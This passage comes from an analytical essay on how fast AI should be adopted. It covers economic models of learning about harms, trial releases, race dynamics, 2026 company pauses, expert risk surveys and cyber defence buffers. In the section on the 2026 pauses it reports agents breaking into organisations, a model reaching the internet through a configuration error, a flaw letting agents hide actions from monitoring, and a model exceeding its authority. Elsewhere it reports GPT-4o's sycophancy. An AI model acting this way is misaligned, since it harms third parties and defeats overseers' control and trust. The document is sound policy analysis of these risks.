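In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, at 2.6% growth, no sector should adopt until year 18, and the last should adopt around year 43. By that standard nobody should be using generative AI yet, but a quarter of US firms already do. The dates depend heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% risk by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser harms. If the average wait for a disaster were five years instead of 20, people would learn sooner that none was coming, and optimal adoption at year 20 would be 71% instead of 3%.

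Irreversibility matters just as much. If only one adopter in ten were unable to switch back, the planner would have 78% of sectors adopt by year 20. If all of them could switch back, the planner would adopt the new technology everywhere as soon as it was better. The planner has no special aversion to risk, so the only reason to wait is the chance of being unable to switch back. That chance may also grow with use, since organisations that depend on AI can lose the staff and systems they would need to go back.

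### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

The table shows that from about year 22, the planner adopts the technology more slowly if it grows at 3.8% a year than if it grows at 2.6%, even though faster growth makes it more useful.

One reason to wait is that damage grows with capability. AI that writes better also writes better disinformation. At 3.8% growth, the present value of losses in a sector stuck with harmful AI is 500 times the first year's loss, compared with 71 times at slower growth. The other reason is that when benefits are growing fast, most of their value lies in the distant future. A few years' delay loses a small part of that value, while a disaster could turn all of it into a loss. In the early years, however, the faster-growing technology's increasing lead outweighs both reasons to wait, so its first adopters should start around year 9 instead of year 18.

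The result depends on the damage in a sector exceeding what the new technology produces there. In the journal version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) add that when damages are small, faster growth calls for faster adoption. They also note that if the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance of large damage justifies a longer wait, even if the average is small.

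Private firms would adopt AI too early in this model because each counts only the damage it bears itself. A social media platform might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms a democracy. For illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set a firm's own damage at the square root of the damage to society, so a sector that causes four units of damage bears two. By the same calculation, at 2.6% growth, firms' adoption would reach 7% at year 20 and 92% at year 30, and would be complete by year 31, about 12 years ahead of the planner. Competition between AI developers could speed adoption further, but firms in the model adopt too early even without it.

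A tax on each sector equal to the expected harm that its firms ignore would correct the timing of adoption. A uniform tax could slow adoption but couldn't change the order in which sectors adopt, and the sectors with the most to gain may be the most dangerous to society. In that case, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a disaster looks unlikely enough.

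### If people learn only by using it

In this model, people learn about AI's harms as time passes, even if nobody adopts it. At 2.6% growth, nobody adopts for 18 years. By then, about 60% of the disasters that were ever going to happen have happened, and people have learned from them without suffering any damage. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is plausible for some dangers, since a laboratory can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks before releasing it. It is less plausible for mass unemployment or the effects of chatbots on a generation of pupils.

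If people instead learned nothing until they used the technology, belief would stay at 20%, and the formula would delay the first adoption from year 18 to about year 37. But it would then leave out a reason to adopt sooner, which is to find out whether the technology is harmful.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models AI adoption over two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so full adoption always reveals whether AI is harmful. A planner then decides how much AI to use in the second period.

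For example, suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period but causes a loss of 4 if AI is harmful, and the planner values the second period at 90% of the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. The table shows how much AI the planner should adopt in the first period. The figures are calculated from the payoffs in Gans's proofs because the cut-off printed in the January 2024 manuscript for the reversible case has a sign reversed.

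| Belief that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt AI fully even if the chance of harm is somewhat higher than the immediate benefits justify. The planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn what to do in the second. When adoption is irreversible, learning makes an optimistic planner more cautious and can lead a mildly pessimistic one to try AI in part of the economy. Gans contrasts this learning through adoption with what he calls "lab learning", which Acemoglu and Lensman assume. Lab learning gives no reason to adopt faster, and it can be a reason to wait when adoption is irreversible.

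The two models disagree mainly about how people discover harm. Gans argues that laboratory tests can find direct effects but may miss those that appear once many people change their behaviour. A new social media algorithm, for example, might look harmless in a short test but have much broader effects after release. He accepts that advance testing works well for medicines and buildings. Acemoglu and Lensman list learning through early adoption as a subject for future work, and add that early adoption may also increase the risk.

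Gans is mostly concerned with harms to jobs, information and cybersecurity that resemble those of earlier technologies. His argument for adopting AI quickly is much less useful when the possible harm is enormous. If the harm would be 1,000 times as large as the benefit, a planner who can't learn from using AI should adopt it only when the chance of harm is below 0.1%. If the planner can learn from use and reverse the adoption, that limit rises to only 0.19%. The information gained would be worth more in a model with more than two periods, but the planner would have to survive the experiment to use it.

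He also points out that abandoning a technology requires an alternative. Developers may concentrate on one design and neglect the others, so that no safer design is ready when people discover the harms. He cites nuclear power as a precedent, because military requirements shaped the choice of reactors more than safety or efficiency did. Public funding for neglected approaches to AI could therefore make adoption easier to reverse.

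### A trial before full release

A society can release an AI system to some users and then decide whether to expand access or withdraw it, rather than releasing it to everyone at once or waiting for laboratory results. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study this approach in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They call the first stage beta testing, after the software industry's practice of giving unfinished products to a small group.

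In their model, the harm that AI does to other people is proportional to the number of users. A larger trial therefore does more harm but is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. If the expected harm is small enough, the best policy is to release the system to everyone at once. Otherwise, the best number of testers is

testers = κ · (a · Λ · N/κ)^(1/(1−a)), up to a maximum of κ

N is the population, and κ (kappa) is the number of testers that guarantees an answer. Λ (lambda) is the expected future gain per person from that answer, divided by the expected immediate loss from adding one user. The exponent a, which is below 1, determines how quickly a larger trial becomes more informative. When a is close to 0, even a tiny trial reveals almost everything. When a is 0.5, the size of the trial grows with the square of Λ, so someone who thinks Λ is twice as high wants a trial four times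 as large.

Developers tend to have the higher Λ. They ignore most of the harm to other people, and Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that they are more optimistic than the regulator about its size. Making developers pay for the harm they cause would fix the problem if both sides agreed about the risk, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little. The regulator could tailor a tax to each developer's optimism, but developers would then have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. Limited liability further weakens the threat of damages, especially for catastrophes, because a company can't pay for harm beyond its means.

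Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should instead limit the number of users in the trial, then approve or forbid full release based on the results. In their model, this achieves the best outcome without anyone needing to know what the developer really believes. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of a developer limiting deployment to learn about risks.

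The trial is useful only if the regulator can act on what it reveals. Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a special case in which the second period of their model carries no weight. Trials then have no value, and the regulator should allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. In Gans's less stark irreversible case, the first adopters can't go back, but their experience can still stop everyone else from following them.

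The assumption that harm is proportional to the number of users fits political polarisation or fraud, but not a system that could help one person start a pandemic, because a trial with a thousand users might include that person. A trial of such a system would have to restrict who uses it and what it can do, as well as how many people use it.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's version of learning through use is iterative deployment, which means releasing successive AI systems and improving the safeguards with experience. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company as "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles" and says that, beyond laboratory experiments, "we must test systems in the real world". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues that the risks are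 real and that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

OpenAI's older statement *Our approach to AI safety* gives a different reason, that "society must have time to update and adjust to increasingly capable AI". This supports releasing AI early and in many small steps, with enough time between them for people to adjust, but not necessarily releasing it fast. A company that released a much stronger model every month could learn a great deal about its products while giving society very little time to adjust.

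Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the burden of proof in the company's *How we think about safety and alignment*. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the document subtly pushes OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a 3% chance of disaster, which falls far short of that standard, can be enough to delay adoption in some sectors.

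OpenAI's best recent evidence for iterative deployment is in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The company wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It does count against relying on lab learning alone. But the use was internal and limited, so it supports a small trial more than a fast public release.

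### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is a better test of the argument. The new version, released on 25 April 2025, turned out to be sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health.

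Many users soon reported that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it, and gave users an earlier version. In Gans's terms, wide use revealed the harm, and adoption was reversible.

However, the sycophancy was common and easy to see, so OpenAI might also have discovered it in a trial with a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollback also restored the software but didn't undo anything people had done on its advice in the meantime.

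The recovery was easy because the harm appeared within days, the people affected could recognise it, and OpenAI controlled the model and still had the old version. Many of the harms that matter for catastrophic risk would not meet all of these conditions.

Some harms are complete before anyone can respond. If a model helped someone make and release a dangerous pathogen, withdrawing the model would not stop the pathogen from spreading. Similarly, if a model aided an attack on equipment that takes years to replace, withdrawing the model would not restore what was destroyed.

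Other harms are too rare for a small trial to find. If one use in a million causes serious harm, a trial of 10,000 uses would have about a 1% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance would require about three million uses. The need for so many uses is a good reason for wide deployment if the harm is a bad piece of advice, but not if it is a catastrophe, because the first case observed would be the event that the trial was supposed to prevent.

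Slow harms may become visible only after the old way of working is gone. After three days of sycophancy, people could use the previous model as before. But if ten years of chatbots in schools had weakened pupils' reasoning, restoring an older model would not help the pupils who had already left.

Undoing a faulty release also depends on who controls the model. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o because it ran the model on its own servers. If it had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone with a copy could have kept using the faulty version.

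## Competition and the time left for testing

A thorough trial before full release takes time, and a company with close rivals may lose customers while it waits. The formula for transition risk allows for the effects of haste but doesn't explain why companies hurry. Models of technological races offer an explanation.

### How a race lowers safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ (mu). The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is

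score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams never finish their systems, so their precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so skill usually decides the race when μ is 10, while the most reckless team nearly always wins when μ is 0.1.

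Suppose two teams compete with e and μ both equal to 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with complete safety. If one team lowers its safety level s by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%, which raises its expected payoff by about 0.01. The cut also adds a 1% chance of disaster, but only if that team wins, so the added risk lowers its expected payoff by about 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both teams make the cut.

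As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is less likely to work. The cutting stops when a further cut would cost as much as it gains:

s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1

For these two teams, s ends up at 0.5. Each still has a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Each team wins a fifth of the time, so its own carelessness harms it less often, and each cut in s still raises its chance of winning as much as it did with one rival.

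Weak teams take the biggest risks when each team knows only its own capability. If all capabilities are known, safety depends on the leader's lead, Δ (delta). Suppose the leader chooses safety s, its probability of avoiding disaster. The runner-up can overtake by lowering its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s·(1 − e) if it lost, where e is how much worse it is for a team if a rival wins safely than if it does so itself. To prevent this, the leader must keep its safety at or below Δ/e. If e is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, the highest safety it can choose is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

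The table gives the chance of disaster in each case, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. Each row after the first changes one input.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

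In this model, it is always safest for teams to know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because no team can then discover that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the enmity between them and on how much skill matters. More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. For example, with enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak enough to take risks.

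In this model, speed is dangerous when teams gain it by skipping precautions, not when it comes from skill. Raising μ, which makes teams more capable on average, lowers the risk in every case. The model therefore supports the claim that a race makes each system worse, but not the claim that fast deployment is dangerous even when the systems are unchanged.

### Uncertain races and early releases

The result about information depends on the highest score winning for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

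e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that leads by 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 98% chance when m is 20. In this model, states that learn a rival's capability compete less if the gap is wide and cut safety drastically if it is narrow. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the reduction in competition is the larger effect unless m is high, so public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge.

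Some researchers expect openness to do harm in a race when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Successive AI models fit that description, which suggests openness would do harm in the AI race. But no single release has yet won that race for good, so the case for secrecy is weaker than the original model suggests. Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to slow down together.

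Both models treat the race as a contest to finish first, but companies release one product after another. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to deploy immediately or test first and deploy later. In the model, the firm that deploys first gains a larger share of the market.

Suppose, for illustration, that two firms each earn 10 if both wait, and 8 if both release early and bear the expected cost of accidents. If only one releases early, the other earns 5. If the early firm earns 13, releasing early is better whatever the rival does, so both firms do it and earn 8. If the early firm earns only 9, each firm prefers to wait as long as the other waits, and releases early only if it fears the other will. Choi and colleagues call this second case a race driven by fear of missing out. A believable promise to wait could prevent it,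 but would not be enough in the first case, because each firm would gain by breaking the promise.

Competition can also make firms too slow to deploy. If their own tests are poor and their technologies are similar, each may prefer to let the other deploy first and learn from what happens. In the model, as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms go from racing to waiting for each other, and then neither deploys early. This is mildly reassuring about very dangerous systems, but it requires firms to recognise the danger and pay for enough of the harm. The model also assumes that they can withdraw an unsafe product before it does any more damage.

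*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, more firms mean faster progress and a higher risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from the catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

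Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI in this model. With few firms it can also lower the risk, because they spend part of the extra money on safety. If one firm can convince the others that it will move cautiously, they should slow down too, so a credible safety pledge may also reduce the risk from rivals.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. The 338 participants in their main analysis played in pairs. In each round, they chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

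Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. Players took as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The estimate also changed sign for players who had just chosen Unsafe.

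The experiment supports the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because each setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

### Testing time and safety promises

In the most direct report of a company shortening its tests, the Financial Times said in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers only days to evaluate its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. Sources said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester calling the change "reckless".

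The time spent on testing is a crude measure of its thoroughness. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and care. OpenAI had also committed to checking how dangerous its models could become after further training on specialised data, for example about biological weapons. The Financial Times found that it had done this only with older, less capable models. This is more telling than the time spent on testing, because automation can't make up for a skipped test. However, the claim that competition caused the hurry comes from unnamed insiders, and nobody has shown that o3 did serious harm as a result.

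OpenAI also changed its safety rules that month to account for competition. Its Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards it requires before releasing models with dangerous capabilities. The 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

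The reasoning behind the clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help from another. In the race models, a firm cuts safety to get ahead, whereas OpenAI's clause lets the company relax its safeguards only after another developer has adopted weaker ones. If every company followed that rule, none could be the first to lower its safeguards, but one careless company would be enough to weaken the requirements at all the others.

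Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

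This condition closely resembles the case in which Armstrong and colleagues assume that all developers know each other's capabilities, where a leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. It also weakens the effect that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hope a commitment to caution will have. Rivals close behind Anthropic can now expect it to keep going, so they have less reason to slow down. The argument for the change is reasonable, since a careful company that stops alone might let a careless one take the lead. But if every company accepts that argument, none will stop when the race is close, which is when the models predict the most danger.

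In these documents, two leading developers said publicly that they expected competition to affect how much safety work they could do. Neither document proves that competition led a company to release an unsafe model.

### The pauses of 2026

Several companies did slow down later that year, even though it put them at some disadvantage. OpenAI paused its product-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached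 three organisations during badly configured tests.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

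OpenAI used those days to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company was already using, some of which let agents reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed. This is good evidence that extra testing time is valuable, because normal work had missed these flaws, but weaker evidence that 11 days were enough. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several more vulnerabilities, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

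All of these pauses followed incidents, which fits the view that companies stop only after something has gone wrong, though it doesn't show that they would otherwise have carried on. Pausing in August may also have lost companies less ground than usual, because two of the leading rivals were holding back some of their work at about the same time. A better test of restraint would be whether a company gives up an advantage before any incident, while its competitors keep going.

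OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to that test. The company shelved the planned October release after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The test result was enough to stop a public release, but the decision came after two incidents that summer and autumn, when OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny.

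Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company also delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He cited the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta as capable of restraining itself. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April, before any of these incidents became public, may be the clearest example of caution in advance. However, it limited who could use the model rather than how fast the company developed new ones.

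Companies can hold back a product when their own tests alarm them, even in a race. There is much weaker evidence that they will stop training before an incident occurs. Learning from incidents is useful when the first ones are small, as they were in 2026, but a company that waits for an incident has no protection if the first one is a catastrophe.

### A survey of 272 experts

Researchers can't calculate the risk from competition using past AI catastrophes, so they have asked experts to estimate it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 people from universities, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons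 and revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, with each person rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy.

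One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave it an average 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.0% to 21.6%. If they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks, the figure fell to 7%, a larger proportional drop than for dangerous capabilities or for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues caution that the experts may have imagined quite different policies when they answered.

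The threshold for catastrophe is also low compared with most writing on catastrophic risk. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage but came nowhere near causing a breakdown of essential systems across countries. Forecasting tournaments with a much higher threshold, 800 million deaths instead of one million, produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The two sets of estimates are for different events, so the gap doesn't show which group is right. But specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

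The 16.6% also cannot be added to the figures for other risks, because a race would probably cause a catastrophe through a cyberattack, a weapon or a misaligned system, and the survey counted those separately. The experts also worked from a definition in which competition makes unsafe releases more likely, so their answers measure how much harm they expect from this effect rather than whether it exists.

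## Whether defences can keep up

Even if a developer tests its model thoroughly, hospitals still have to update their software and governments still have to write rules. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's calendar counterexample, faster technology raised the total risk because safeguards like these couldn't speed up with it. Real safeguards vary widely in how much they can speed up, and the best measurements of this come from software security.

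### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, described the gap between the leading AI models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer. Her starting point is that training the best model of the day gets more expensive over time, but matching any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later.

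A government that wanted to keep a particular dangerous capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, away from criminals forever would therefore have to monitor more and more people, and the monitoring would become less effective. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion.

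Toner argues that limits on access can only buy time, and that people should use this buffer to prepare. Developers lengthen the buffer when they keep their strongest models private for a while. Good forecasts also lengthen it, because defenders can start work before the capability exists. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. She suggests using it for measures such as stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, but offers these only as a sketch because she isn't a biosecurity expert.

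Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will succeed. She would be pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new kinds of attack arrived within a few years, together with economic and geopolitical upheaval. Her argument also excludes people losing control of AI systems. A buffer doesn't protect against a system that is already dangerous while only its developer has it.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

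*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what people could do with the time. It divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restrictions on models affect the first two steps. Adaptation means taking those two as given and trying to interrupt the later ones.

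Suppose a terrorist group wants to use AI to attack a power grid. Avoidance makes the attempt less likely, for example through international agreements that help police trace and prosecute the group. Defence makes the attempt less likely to work, for example by repairing flaws in the grid's software beforehand. Remedy limits the damage once the power is off, through backup generators in hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

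Some of these measures depend on the pace of AI much more than others. Each repair removes one flaw, so if attackers find flaws twice as fast, defenders have to repair them twice as fast. A hospital's backup generator works whichever flaw the attackers used, even one that nobody else had found. It takes time to buy and install, but the hospital doesn't need a new one each time models improve. Remedies probably matter more for catastrophic risk than their place at the end of the list suggests, since a blackout becomes a catastrophe only if it lasts or spreads.

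### How far open models lag behind

The buffer for a capability ends at the latest when a company publishes the weights of a model that has it, because anyone can then run a private copy, often with the safeguards easily removed. The buffer can end sooner if someone steals a closed model or bypasses its safeguards. To estimate the lag between closed and open models, analysts find the closed models that the best open model can match and check how much earlier they came out.

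Open models have trailed the best closed models in general ability by an average of about four months since January 2026, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimated in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Their research group, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, had put the gap at about three months in October 2025, according to its *Open-weight models*, so the gap doesn't appear to be closing.

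The lag is somewhat longer for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that leading open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The best open model in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it matched closed models four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only a model nearly seven months older, although AISI had fewer of those tests and trusted them less.

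Two other estimates fall in the same range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measured Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The firm Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

The true gap could be longer or shorter. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, argues that public benchmarks make the general gap look only a little over half its real size. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and attackers might. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the analyses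 of software flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate its Claude Mythos model. In one of them, however, the tester gave the models the relevant snippets of code, so they had much less searching to do.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Two later models exceeded that trend. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, open models' lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones can, a useful advantage for defenders with access to closed models. But if the trend continued, an 18-month defence project would have to prepare for tools able to handle tasks about 14 times as long as tools could handle when it began.

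### From disclosure to attack

Once attackers have capable models, defenders face a separate and much shorter race over each flaw. It begins when the flaw becomes public, if not earlier, and ends for each organisation when it installs a patch (an update that repairs the flaw).

Attackers were often ahead of defenders before the strongest models of 2026 appeared. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of the security company's incident investigations in 2025. According to a summary, Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), attackers on average first used a flaw seven days before a patch existed.

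An average like this can hide a wide spread. If attackers used half of the flaws 30 days before the patch and the other half 16 days after it, the average would be minus seven, but prompt patching would stop attacks through half of the flaws. The average also leaves out flaws that attackers never used, which are the great majority. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, twice as many as in 2024 but 0.8% of the number disclosed.

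There is much less evidence about how long organisations take to patch. An industry column, SC Media's *Teams need runtime prevention that stops AI-based malicious threats before they execute* (2025), says that most patch in cycles of several weeks or months. That is a rough generalisation rather than a measurement. Even if only the slower half of organisations took that long, they would remain open to attack long after a flaw became public.

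AI has sped up attackers' work. Building an exploit, a working method of using a flaw to break in, used to take an experienced professional weeks or months. AI models can now do it in hours, according to Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Firefox browser, whose developers publish repairs before the finished update reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned published repairs into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. To use one, an attacker would still need to lure victims to a malicious website.

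The events that security professionals named "Black October" show how little time defenders may have. On 21 October 2026 the foundation behind PHP, a programming language that reportedly runs on around 70% of websites, announced two critical flaws. Two groups working with AI had found them independently. The foundation gave 18 hours' notice of a patch so that website operators could prepare, but the details leaked more than 12 hours before the patch was due, according to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*. Several European governments took websites offline. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare said attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions. The official patch didn't cover older versions of PHP, and a volunteer helped provide updates for those.

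In this case the defenders found the flaws first and still lost most of their head start within hours. Experts disagree about how much harm such discoveries cause. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer tool curl, told Reuters that the flaws AI finds tend to be exotic and hard to exploit. Switching websites off also worked as an emergency defence. A government can manage without a website for a day, but a hospital or power station may not be able to switch off its systems.

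### When a buffer is long enough

Suppose defenders need P months to find and repair the flaws that a new model can exploit. After that, half of the organisations still exposed install the repairs every H months. If attackers get a comparable model B months after it first appears, and B is longer than P, then

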